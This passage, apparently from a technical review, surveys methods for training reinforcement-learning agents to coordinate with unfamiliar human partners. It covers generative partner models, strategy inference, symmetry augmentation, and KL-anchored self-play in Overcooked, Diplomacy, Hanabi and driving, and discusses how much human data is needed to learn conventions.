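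Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent trained with it encounters more situations, and this variety might help even if the clone didn't resemble people. They thought this unlikely, partly because agents from population-based training still failed, even though that training should also have made them more robust.

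Later evidence from *OvercookedV2* makes the explanation more plausible. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) expanded an agent's training to include the kinds of states it might reach with an unfamiliar partner. They concluded that zero-shot coordination fails in the original Overcooked largely because agents see too few states during training, and that the game is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. A high score in Overcooked is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned a partner's conventions. Most of the later methods described here also rely on versions of this game, so the same caution applies to them.

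Carroll and colleagues suggested several improvements. A designer could record people playing with the current agent and retrain the clone on these games, which would correct the clone's errors in the situations the agent reaches. A designer could also train the agent with many partner models instead of one, or let it work out during play which model fits its partner. Later researchers developed these ideas, especially the last two.

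### Sampling many partners from one model

A single clone combines the habits of everyone in the data. If half the recorded cooks go clockwise and half go anticlockwise, the clone may choose a direction at random each time, which no real cook does. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that replaces the single clone with a generative model that can produce many different partners.

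The model is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the record of a game, τ, into a list of 16 numbers, z, that represents a player's style. Its decoder predicts the player's next action from z and from what the player has seen and done so far. Training aims to

maximise Σ log p(aₜ | z, history) − β KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I)),

averaged over the recorded games. The first term is behavioural cloning with the player's style as an extra input. The second keeps the encodings, q(z | τ), close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, N(0, I), by penalising the difference between the two. A value of z drawn at random from this distribution should then produce a plausible player. (The paper prints a plus sign before β, but the encodings would then move away from the standard distribution.)

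In every training episode, the program draws a new z, and the newcomer plays with the resulting partner. The newcomer learns from the team's reward and does not imitate anyone.

The generative model can learn from simulated agents, from people or from both. To use both, Liang and colleagues first trained it on 100,000 games between simulated agents, then adjusted it with a small number of human games. They also sampled z near the average encoding of the human games, so that the newcomer trained more often with human-like partners.

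The paper calls all of these versions zero-shot because the agent has never met the particular person it plays with. In Hu and colleagues' sense, only the version trained on simulated agents could qualify, because the others use recordings of the kind of partner the agent will meet.

Eighty people recruited online played one-minute games with agents of each type. The games took place in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a more complicated version in which cooks could make onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient could spoil a dish. The table gives average team scores for five of the nine agents. The simulated population came from a method that encourages its members to behave differently from each other.

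| Training partners | Human data | Counter Circuit | Two-soup kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA trained on that population | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| One clone of human players | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA trained on human games | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA trained on both | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

GAMMA trained on both sources scored highest in each kitchen. The paper reports a lead over the strongest competing method of 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in the two-soup kitchen, but the lead calculated from the scores is about 20% and 9%, respectively. In the two-soup kitchen, the strongest competitor was the best response to a single clone, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). With only human games to learn from, GAMMA did no better there than the single-clone method. Liang and colleagues attribute GAMMA's limits to the small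 amount of human data.

The same study shows how a test can reward agents for exploiting model errors. In Counter Circuit, GAMMA trained on both sources scored no higher than the best response to a clone when each played with a human proxy, but it scored 91 to the best response's 54 when they played with people. The clone and the proxy come from similar data and can share the same mistakes, so an agent that has learned to exploit the clone may also do well with the proxy. Liang and colleagues therefore did not rely on the proxy to judge agents trained on human data.

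Sampling cannot supply a strategy that is missing from the data altogether. In the two-soup kitchen, one simulated population contained no agents that used tomatoes, and GAMMA produced none either. With that population, GAMMA raised the score with human partners only from 27 to 35.

### Working out the partner's strategy during play

GAMMA trains a single policy that has to suit every partner. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, agents trained as a common best response to a population tend to become generalists that don't adapt to individual partners. The paper describes an earlier method, MESH, that sorts recorded games between people into clusters and learns a strategy from each. During play, MESH blends these strategies according to how well each explains the partner's recent actions. *CooT* instead gives the agent's network a record of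 its earlier episodes with the partner, so the agent can respond differently to different partners in the same situation.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) combines strategy clusters with a generative model like GAMMA's. The method, TALENTS, uses only simulated partners:

- An autoencoder learns to represent the strategies of simulated agents by predicting their next several actions.
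- A clustering algorithm divides the encoded strategies into K types.
- The newcomer trains with partners generated from one type at a time. It is told the type, which makes some of its own actions more likely and others less so.
- During play with a new partner, the agent estimates the type from the partner's actions and responds accordingly.

The last step gives every type c a weight w_c, which starts at 1/K. If the model for type c gave the partner's latest action a probability p_c, the program multiplies w_c by p_c raised to the power η, which controls the speed of learning. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and replaces each with

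(1 − α)w_c + α/K.

The agent responds to the type with the highest weight. The small share α/K keeps every type in consideration, in case the partner changes strategy.

As an invented example of the sharing step, suppose there are two types, A and B, with η = 1 and α = 0.05, and each action the partner takes has probability 0.8 under its current type and 0.2 under the other. After 20 actions of type A, an agent without the sharing step would put the odds of A at 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. If the partner then switched to B, the agent would need another 20 actions to return to even odds. With the sharing step, the weight of B never falls below 0.025, and B becomes the more likely type three actions after the switch. In an experiment that swapped the partner halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without this step failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

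A mathematical bound limits how much worse the rule's predictions can be than those of the best sequence of types chosen in hindsight. The paper infers that, with an unfamiliar partner, the agent will do no worse than a best response to the most similar known type. But the bound applies to errors in predicting the partner's actions, and the agent can still lose many points from a small prediction error.

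The tests used a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and timed orders. When the training partners were agents with varied preferences, TALENTS scored 842 with unfamiliar agents in an open kitchen, compared with 574 for GAMMA and 470 for a plain best response to the population. In a kitchen that forced the cooks to divide the work, the plain best response scored highest, with 79 to TALENTS's 57 and GAMMA's 48. The paper suggests that TALENTS and GAMMA trained with too many unhelpful partners, which gave them little reward to learn from.

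TALENTS also scored significantly higher than both rivals in a study where 119 people each played one four-minute round with each agent. The version of GAMMA in this study had learned only from simulated agents, and the study did not test the version that uses human games.

People typically made three or four moves in the time an agent could make ten, so the experimenters slowed the agents down. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) addresses such differences by giving simulated partners human-like delays and limits on perception during training. The evidence for this approach is still preliminary.

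### Keeping the agent's skills distinct

An agent can adapt to different partners only if it has learned different ways to behave. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the agent into a manager, which chooses a skill, and a lower-level policy, which carries the skill out over several steps. When the agent is rewarded only for the task, its skills often all converge on the same behaviour, so the manager's choice of skill makes no difference.

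Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, add a reward for keeping skills apart. In state s, the lower-level policy receives an extra

τ KL(π(· | s, z) ‖ π(· | s))

for using skill z. Here π(· | s, z) gives the action probabilities under that skill, π(· | s) is their average over all skills, weighted by how often the manager chooses each, and τ sets the size of the reward. If two equally common skills always choose different actions, the KL term is log 2, or about 0.69. If they choose the same action, it is zero. The weight τ falls from 1 to 0.05 during training, so the agent explores different behaviours early on and concentrates on the task later.

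This reward only makes the skills different from each other. Ahmad and colleagues say that it ties each skill to a partner's style, but the formula contains nothing about the partner. The manager has to learn which skill suits which partner from the team's reward and from the partners it trains with.

The partners in IAD were 16 simulated agents with different styles and levels of ability. The method used human data only to build a human proxy for testing. It outscored three other methods in all five of the original Overcooked kitchens, both with unfamiliar simulated agents and with the human proxy.

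Thirty people then took part in a comparison of IAD with HiPT, an earlier hierarchical method, and 24 completed it. IAD scored higher in every kitchen, with 118 against HiPT's 80 in Cramped Room and 35 against 20 in Forced Coordination. The paper reports gains of 22% to 47%, but the scores in its table work out to gains of 30% to 75%. The table contains only averages, so it is hard to tell how much the results varied between people. The study also didn't include an agent trained on human data.

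### Relabelling the partners' conventions

When the differences between conventions come from symmetries, a designer can create new partners without training or recording any. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, take a set of training partners and rename their conventions at random. A partner that drives on the left becomes one that drives on the right in half the episodes. The newcomer A learns to

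maximise the average of J(φ(π_A), π_j) over partners j and symmetries φ.

The program renames what the newcomer observes and translates its actions back, which has the same effect as applying the renaming to the partner. Other-play uses the same symmetries to discourage agents from adopting arbitrary conventions. In this method, the partners keep their conventions, and the newcomer learns to recognise and follow the one its current partner uses.

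Hammond and colleagues show this in a game with ten equivalent levers and two rounds. The two players earn 1 point in each round if they pull the same lever, and they see each other's choice after the first round. The newcomer trains with five partners, each of which sticks to a different lever. With ordinary best-response training, it learns to guess one of these five levers in the first round and copy its partner in the second, for an average of 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 points. When it is tested with partners for all ten levers, it averages only 0.6, because it has not learned to copy the five unfamiliar ones. If it trains with renamed partners instead, it averages 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 points in both training and testing.

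In Hanabi, Hammond and colleagues trained newcomers with six self-play agents and tested them with other agents from the same population. Renaming the colours raised the average score from 13.1 to 15.4 out of 25. With one training partner, the gain was smaller, from 8.2 to 9.1. Renaming also helped the newcomers trained with six partners when they played with other-play agents, raising their score from 15.7 to 17.7.

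The method uses no human data, but the designer must know the game's symmetries, and the training partners must have conventions that renaming can change. Hammond and colleagues propose checking the second condition before training by measuring how much the score of each pair of partners changes, on average, when they rename one of the two. The change was large for self-play agents and small for other-play agents, and renaming made no significant difference to newcomers trained with other-play agents.

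Renaming can also hurt performance. The newcomers learned to give fewer colour hints, because a hint might mean something different to each renamed partner. They then did worse with agents trained by off-belief learning, which often need to know a card's colour before they play it.

A designer with records of one group would usually have no reason to rename that group's convention, because the newcomer can follow it from the start.

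## Keeping self-play close to recorded human behaviour

A clone of human players can guide self-play without joining the game as a partner. The program penalises each agent when its action probabilities differ from the frozen clone's. A clone used this way is called an anchor policy.

The anchor extends an idea from observationally augmented self-play (OSP), whose supervised term makes recorded actions more likely in the states where the partners took them. Most states that an agent visits in training are missing from the records, so the supervised term has no direct effect there. An anchor gives action probabilities for every observation, so the penalty applies in every state the agent visits.

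### Measuring the distance from the anchor

The penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Let π(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a in some situation, and τ(a) the probability that the anchor takes it. The KL divergence of the agent from the anchor is

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)),

where the sum runs over all the actions. It is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If the anchor splits its choices 90 to 10 between two actions and the agent splits them evenly, the divergence is 0.51.

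Swapping the two policies changes the divergence. With the same numbers, D(τ ‖ π) is 0.37. D(π ‖ τ) becomes infinite if the agent ever takes an action that the anchor never takes, and D(τ ‖ π) becomes infinite if the agent never takes an action that the anchor sometimes takes.

The second version is closely related to OSP. It equals Σ τ(a) log τ(a) − Σ τ(a) log π(a), and the agent can change only the last sum. Minimising the divergence therefore makes the anchor's likely actions more likely for the agent too. This is OSP's supervised term with the anchor's actions in place of the recorded ones, and the states the agent visits in place of the recorded states.

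Far from the records, the anchor's probabilities are still guesses, and the penalty pulls the agent towards them.

### How the penalty changes a decision

Suppose the agent makes a single choice, and Q(a) is the total reward it can expect after action a. It looks for the policy that will

maximise Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ D(π ‖ τ),

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The solution is

π*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

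where Z is the sum of τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) over all the actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, take logarithms and rearrange to get Q(a) = λ log(π*(a)/τ(a)) + λ log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

λ log Z − λ D(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π. It is zero when π equals π* and lowers the total otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

For example, suppose the anchor chooses the first of two actions 90% of the time, and the first action is worth 1.0 and the second 1.5. With λ = 1, the two terms before dividing by Z are 0.9e¹ ≈ 2.45 and 0.1e¹·⁵ ≈ 0.45, so the first action still has a probability of 0.85. The table gives this probability for other values of λ, and for when the two actions are worth the same.

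| Weight λ | First action, if the second is worth 0.5 more | First action, if both are worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

The last column is the important one for conventions. Dividing the formula for action a by the formula for action b gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = (τ(a)/τ(b)) × exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/λ).

If the two actions have equal values, the exponential is 1 and the policy keeps the anchor's proportions, however small λ is. A light penalty can therefore let the agent drop a human habit that lowers its reward, yet still make it follow people when the actions are equally good. Using D(τ ‖ π) instead changes the formula, but equally good actions still keep the anchor's proportions.

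The agent gives up some reward to stay close to the anchor. If a* is the best action, the expected loss is at most λ log(1/τ(a*)), because the agent could always choose a* and incur exactly that penalty. With λ = 0.1, this limit is 0.23 if the anchor takes the best action one time in ten, and 1.4 if it does so one time in a million. An anchored agent may therefore miss a good action that people almost never take.

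In self-play, the values also depend on what the other agents do. Suppose two agents each choose left or right and get 1 point if they match, and both have an anchor that chooses left 90% of the time. If each chooses left with probability p, left is worth p and right is worth 1 − p. Both policies satisfy the formula when

p/(1 − p) = 9 exp((2p − 1)/λ).

With λ = 1, the only solution is p ≈ 0.96. The agents choose left more often than people do because each has a partner who usually chooses left. With λ = 0.1, they can settle on left almost all the time or on right more than 99.9% of the time, because a sure point for matching outweighs the penalty for choosing right. They can no longer settle on right when λ is above about 0.18. In this invented example, a weak anchor leads the agents to left only if they don't start out favouring right too strongly.

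### Searching for better moves near human play

Cloned players are often weaker than the people they copy, partly because strong players plan ahead and clones do not. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to close this gap in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* by adding search, which simulates possible continuations before choosing a move. In chess and Go, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores moves that look valuable or that have high probability under a given policy. When that policy is cloned from human play, the search approximately maximises value with a KL penalty for deviating from it.

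The chess clones were trained on online games at three skill levels, about 10 million for each. With 50 simulated continuations per move, search raised the share of human moves predicted correctly from 51.1% to 51.3% for the weakest players and from 53.2% to 54.3% for the strongest. In Go, where the clone learned from professional games, the share rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. The gains are small but reliable, with standard errors of about 0.1 percentage points.

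These results used the best weight on the clone. With too little weight, accuracy in predicting the strongest chess players fell to 52.4%, below the clone's own accuracy. But with some settings, the planning agent predicted people better than the clone did and also beat it in over 90% of games. A planning agent can evidently be stronger than a clone and still play more like people, especially skilled people.

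Jacob and colleagues did not test these agents against people, and chess and Go do not require players to coordinate. They also report results for Diplomacy and Hanabi, which do. In Diplomacy, penalised search predicted human moves as well as the clone did and played much better. In Hanabi, it predicted human moves about as well as the clone or better, and scored much higher.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. An order can support another player's move, and a player can hardly win without such help. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they have to signal and recognise cooperation through their orders.

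An earlier agent, DORA, learned Diplomacy by self-play without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player, zero-sum version but did badly with unfamiliar players in the full game. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that there may be arbitrarily many conventions for cooperating, and people may use only a few of them.

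Starting self-play from a human clone did not keep it close to human play. Bakhtin and colleagues measured how often an agent's most likely move matched a person's in about 630 games that the clone had not seen. Both DORA and a version that started from a clone moved away from human play during training.

Their own agents, called Diplodocus, keep a fixed anchor throughout self-play. On each turn, the program lists likely actions for every player and repeatedly revises their probabilities. At each revision, an action's probability is proportional to

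exp[(Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)].

Here Q(a) is the average reward that action a would have earned against the other players' choices so far, and κ shrinks towards zero. Once κ is negligible, this becomes the one-step formula, except that the values now depend on the other players' anchored behaviour.

The program also draws λ at random for each simulated player. Players with a high λ play much like the clone, while those with a low λ calculate more. The agent chooses its move by assuming it faces this mixture of players, but uses a low λ itself. It therefore responds to players who have human habits but blunder less than the clone.

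Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and nobody knew which player was the agent. One agent, BRBot, was an approximate best response to the human clone. Scores were based on the squares of players' supply-centre counts, and an equal share would be about 14%.

| Agent | Average score against other agents | Average score against people | Tournament rank among 43 players |
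|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

"High" and "Low" refer to the weights used in training. The scores against people have standard errors of three to four points, so the tournament does not establish that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. Diplodocus was clearly ahead of BRBot in games against other agents, where the standard errors were one point. DORA's low score fits the explanation that self-play alone led it to conventions people don't use.

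Three expert players also judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, and each named one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

### Hanabi

In Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to tell each other what to play. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a Hanabi agent on about 235,000 two-player games from a public website. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* later built its human-like test partners from a large set of recorded Hanabi games.

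The method, piKL3, applies the anchor three times:

- Search around the human clone generates 250,000 new games at several values of λ. A model trained on these games can imitate players of different skill.
- A newcomer learns a best response to this improved model. It chooses the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a), which is the most likely action under the one-step formula.
- During play, the newcomer searches for serious mistakes but stays close to the policy it learned in training.

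The second step discourages the newcomer from exploiting the clone's errors. If two actions have almost the same value, the anchor makes the newcomer prefer the one people would expect. The last step helps when a partner does something that didn't occur in training, because simulating a few moves is often enough to reveal a disastrous outcome.

In the first experiment, 56 people of varying skill each played with a human expert, a best response to the plain clone, and piKL3. They averaged 14.5, 16.7 and 17.2 out of 25 respectively, with standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5. The two agents scored about the same, and piKL3's lead over the human experts was modest compared with the uncertainty. When the participants were experts, they scored 23.1 with another expert and 19.3 with piKL3. Hu and colleagues think this is because experts share a few well-known sets of conventions. Most of the recorded games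 also came from weaker players.

In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the other agent (p = 0.097), and 32% of their games with piKL3 were perfect, compared with 23% with the other agent (p = 0.058). Neither difference reaches the usual threshold for significance. Hu and colleagues could not run enough games to test each of the three steps separately, so it is unclear which of them helped.

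Hu and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the large amount of data needed for the initial clone. They also suggest that OSP may not represent partners of many skill levels when the records combine many people's games. Their agent avoids this problem by training with a model that can play at several levels.

### Driving with half an hour of recordings

Research on driving has used far less human data. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) used behavioural cloning to train an anchor policy on 200 nine-second recordings, 30 minutes in total. They then trained a second policy by self-play in a simulator, with a small penalty for differing from the anchor. The reward was 1 for reaching a destination and 0 otherwise, and the simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road.

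They tested the policy on 10,000 new traffic scenes, in which one car followed the policy and the others replayed recorded traffic. The anchor reduced the collision rate from 27.3% to 14.7% and raised the share of destinations reached from 67.4% to 76.3%. But the car left the road more often, in 9.3% of cases compared with 7.0%. The clone alone reached only 44% of its destinations.

When Cornelisse and Vinitsky converted the recordings into steering and acceleration commands and ran these in the simulator, the car left the road more than 12% of the time. On the same scenes, the anchored policies left the road only 2% to 4% of the time, because they had learned from the reward not to copy many of the bad actions.

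In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a much faster simulator to study how much data the anchor needs. They trained anchors on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of manual driving by expert drivers. They then trained each policy by self-play for 20 billion steps of 0.1 seconds each, or about 63 years of driving. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

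The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. It did not directly reward keeping a safe distance or giving way. Cornelisse and colleagues compared the policy with SMART, a leading model that imitates recorded traffic. Its largest version learned from 500,000 recordings, which they count as 52 days of driving.

The table gives results for driving among recorded traffic in 10,000 new scenes. A collision counts as the policy's fault if the other vehicle is in front and the policy's car is moving towards it. A trip counts as safe if the car reaches its destination without any collision and without leaving the road.

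| Human driving used | At-fault collisions, self-play | All collisions, self-play | Safe trips, self-play | At-fault collisions, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 96.7% | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 94.1% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 96.8% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 97.3% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 97.6% | 3.3% |
| 52 days | – | – | – | 1.6% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made no clear difference to them. With only 10 minutes, the policy caused fewer collisions than with no data but was involved in more overall. The share of safe trips was almost the same with 30 minutes of data as with none, because the anchored policy left the road more often (1.4% compared with 0.6%). The anchor mainly improved how the policy dealt with other vehicles.

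The anchored policy's collisions were also less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much each at-fault collision changed the speed of the policy's car. The change exceeded 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious injuries become much more likely, in 23.3% of the 213 collisions without an anchor and about 2% of the 62 collisions with one.

### What the driving policy learned from people

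Most of the visible change was in speed. Unanchored cars finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, while anchored cars took 6.4. Reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, which encourages a policy to arrive as early as possible, but people usually don't drive this way. The anchor reduced the average error along the direction of travel from 13.3 to 5.6 metres and the sideways error from 2.4 to 1.3 metres.

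In videos of the simulations, the anchored cars kept larger gaps, gave way at junctions and avoided cutting in. Other drivers rely on these habits, but slower and more careful driving could reduce collisions even if the policy had learned no convention in the strict sense. The study does not separate the two effects. A test with two incompatible driving conventions would be needed to show whether half an hour of data is enough to pick the right one.

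The 30-minute figure also leaves out some of the information taken from people. The simulator used road maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. The policies never learned from the actions in most of these scenes, but training on a wider variety of scenes greatly reduced at-fault collisions. With a 30-minute anchor, the collision rate fell from 14% with 10 scenes to 0.7% with 50,000. Cornelisse and colleagues consider such data much cheaper to collect than driving demonstrations.

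A recorded car cannot brake or move aside for the policy's car and may hit it from behind, so the researchers counted at-fault collisions separately. They also trained policies among recorded traffic, with no other learning agents. These policies had even lower at-fault collision rates in that traffic, 0.2% to 0.3%, but did worse than self-play policies when every car used the same policy. A good score among recorded cars can therefore partly reflect practice with traffic that never reacts.

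Another test used simulated drivers that follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed to the car in front. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, a 30-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions with these drivers from 5.8% to 4.4% after training on 1,000 maps. Among recorded traffic in the same scenes, it reduced them from 7.6% to 5.9%. Neither test involved people who could respond to the car as they normally would.

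The best anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of these difficult scenes with recorded traffic. The paper says they kept their lead over SMART there, but it also reports 2.7% for SMART with 52 days of data, which is within that range. Their clear advantage in ordinary scenes may therefore not hold where coordination matters most. SMART also remained closest to human driving on a standard measure of realism, scoring 0.755, compared with 0.725 for anchored self-play and 0.680 for self-play alone.

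It is not fully clear why such a weak anchor helps. The clone trained on 30 minutes of data completed only 37% of its trips safely among recorded traffic, while the policy anchored to it completed 97%, so self-play must have corrected many of the clone's mistakes. Cornelisse and colleagues do not know how much the result depends on the clone's quality, or on how evenly the clone spreads probability over actions.

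Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* that imitation misses the norms behind people's behaviour. They analysed 3,456 simulated encounters in which one person controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle, and derived three principles: make the outcome clear early, let one party yield when the other claims priority, and respect whoever has the advantage. They wrote these principles into the instructions for language models and trained small, fast policies to copy the resulting behaviour. When these policies played with people, the combined scores were 43% higher than those of two people playing together.

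Policies that imitated the human encounters did less well in games between models. A policy cloned from only the smoothest encounters did worse than policies cloned from a wider range, probably because its training data had no examples of people recovering from a bad start. An anchor made only from the best human play could have the same gap. But Yang and colleagues did not test self-play with an anchor, so their results do not show that this method would fail to learn these norms.

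### Keeping a learned language

Learning from people once and then switching to self-play may not be enough to keep agents understandable to people. Suppose two agents, a speaker and a listener, have learned English but now train only with each other. If the speaker starts to say "dog" for cats and the listener adjusts, they lose no reward. Their language can gradually stop making sense to English speakers even as their scores improve, a problem called language drift.

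Lowe and colleagues found that agents should learn from the records first and return to them during self-play. Starting with the records spares agents the difficult task of inventing a useful language. The researchers compared several ways of returning to the records.

In one schedule, each update uses the records with probability q and self-play otherwise. With small updates of equal size, this has the same average effect as adding a supervised term with weight λ = q/(1 − q) to the self-play loss, much as OSP does. If a quarter of the updates use records, λ is 1/3.

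A stricter option is to freeze the speaker once it has learned from the records, so that only the listener changes during self-play. This stops the speaker from drifting, but also from improving. Lowe and colleagues found that agents trained this way did not do well in self-play, and tried freezing the speaker at random times instead.

Even with supervised updates, the records may leave part of the language undetermined. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents from different random starting points on the same 10,000 image captions. The agents often interpreted the same image differently, and some did much better than others when playing with agents from other pairs. The researchers then trained one student to imitate a group of such agents. This improved performance in the image game, where descriptions can vary much more than in their simpler game with objects.

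## How much data is enough, and what data cannot show

How many records a newcomer needs depends on how many equilibria the game has and how many of them each record rules out. Twenty observations were enough for Lerer and Peysakhovich's newcomer to drive on the correct side of the road, but the agents that Lowe and colleagues trained on the same 10,000 captions often interpreted an image differently. A newcomer can identify a convention from data only when a single equilibrium fits them. If two equilibria would produce the same records equally often, more records of that kind do not help to distinguish them.

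### Counting the conventions that fit

On the invented road with five segments, one observed car was enough to identify the convention when changing sides carried a penalty. Suppose instead that changing sides carries no penalty. Drivers then do best by matching their partner on each segment separately, so all 2⁵ = 32 ways of assigning sides are conventions. If the records cover k segments, 2⁵⁻ᵏ conventions still fit them. The table, calculated for this example, also gives the average number of segments on which a newcomer will be on the wrong side if it guesses wherever it has no record.

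| Segments observed | Conventions left, costly switching | Conventions left, free switching | Average mismatches, free switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 32 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With free switching, an observation on one segment gives no information about the others. A hundred records from the first segment leave 16 conventions possible. If each record comes from a random segment, the designer needs about 11 records on average to see all five. Self-play will also settle on a side for each unobserved segment, but which side it settles on is a matter of chance.

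The number of hours or records in a dataset is a poor measure of whether it is large enough. Half an hour of driving data worked well as an anchor for self-play, but the same amount may be plenty for learning a habit that drivers follow everywhere and useless for learning one specific to a single junction.

A newcomer may not need to identify the whole convention. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's communication game, a record of the symbol for one of the three landmarks leaves 342 of the 6,840 possible languages, and a record for a second leaves 18. A new speaker still needs to learn the third symbol, but a new listener can respond correctly without knowing which of the 18 languages is in use, because any symbol it hasn't seen before must refer to the remaining landmark.

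### When the group has no single, stable convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich can use so few records because they assume that the partners play an equilibrium. Suppose there is again a penalty for changing sides, but out of habit the partner drives on the left for two segments and on the right for three. A designer with one record from a left-hand segment would infer "left everywhere". The newcomer would then lose 3 points for mismatches, while the best response, staying on the right, would lose 2. With records from more segments, the designer could see that no equilibrium fits and train against a clone of the partner instead.

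Records from several groups can also mislead. Suppose that, on the road with free switching, one group always drives on the left and another always drives on the right. If the dataset has one record from the first group on segment 1 and one from the second group on segment 2, eight conventions fit the data, but neither group follows any of them. The designer can avoid this by labelling each record with its group. The newcomer then has to find out which group it has joined, and may need to watch its partners during play.

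Conventions can also change after the designer collects the data. If a group has a 10% chance each month of switching sides on a segment, a six-month-old record matches the current side with probability (1 + 0.8⁶)/2, or about 63%. Collecting more records on the same day would not help, because a switch makes all of them wrong at once.

### Partners who learn during play

Partners may also change their behaviour in response to the newcomer, as people did in the Overcooked experiments of Carroll and colleagues. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) studies how much data a newcomer needs to cooperate with such partners. In its setting, two players repeat the same game for T stages and choose from N actions at each stage. Each player has a private type that determines its payoffs, which range from 0 to 1. The designer has records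 of K complete episodes between members of a population, including their types. The newcomer then meets a member whose type it doesn't know.

Suppose two drivers repeatedly meet at a narrow bridge. If one goes and the other waits, the one who goes gets 1 and the one who waits gets 0.5. If both go or both wait, neither gets anything. A driver's type could be how much they mind waiting.

Loftin and colleagues make two assumptions about the population:

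- Consistency means that, whatever its partner does, a member earns on average at most ε less per stage than its best single action would have earned against the same moves by the partner. This holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
- Compatibility means that when two members meet, there is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium of the one-stage game that would give each of them at most ε more per stage than they actually earn. This also holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal here if no other equilibrium is better for both players.

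If a newcomer always goes first at the bridge, a consistent partner will learn to wait most of the time, because waiting earns the partner 0.5 and going earns nothing.

Players can cooperate consistently but poorly. In a game where two players get 2 each for matching on A and 1 each for matching on B, both can settle on B because neither gains by switching to A alone. If the whole population does this, even unlimited records will contain no example of the better outcome.

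Compatible players who are not consistent may punish a single mistake for the rest of the episode, so a newcomer would have to copy one of them perfectly.

Even a population with both properties can be impossible to join without data. Loftin and colleagues describe a population whose members encode their types in their first k actions. Each pair then plays an equilibrium that the population has chosen for their two types. If a partner gives an unknown code, or its later behaviour reduces a member's payoff too much, the member switches to a learning rule that protects its own payoff. Members cooperate well with each other, but a stranger is unlikely to guess the code.

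### Imitating first and committing later

A lower bound on the data follows from counting these opening sequences. There are N²ᵏ possible sequences of both players' first k actions. If the records contain M of them and all are equally likely, the newcomer fails with probability

(1 − 1/Nᵏ)(1 − M/N²ᵏ).

The first factor is the chance that a random guess is wrong when the needed opening is missing from the records, and the second is the chance that it is missing. The formula implies that with two actions and three opening moves, the newcomer must have seen at least 57 of the 64 sequences to keep the risk of failure below 10%. With five actions, it must have seen at least 14,050 of 15,625. The theorem correctly states that the required number grows as N²ᵏ, but its proof mistakenly ends with N³ᵏ.

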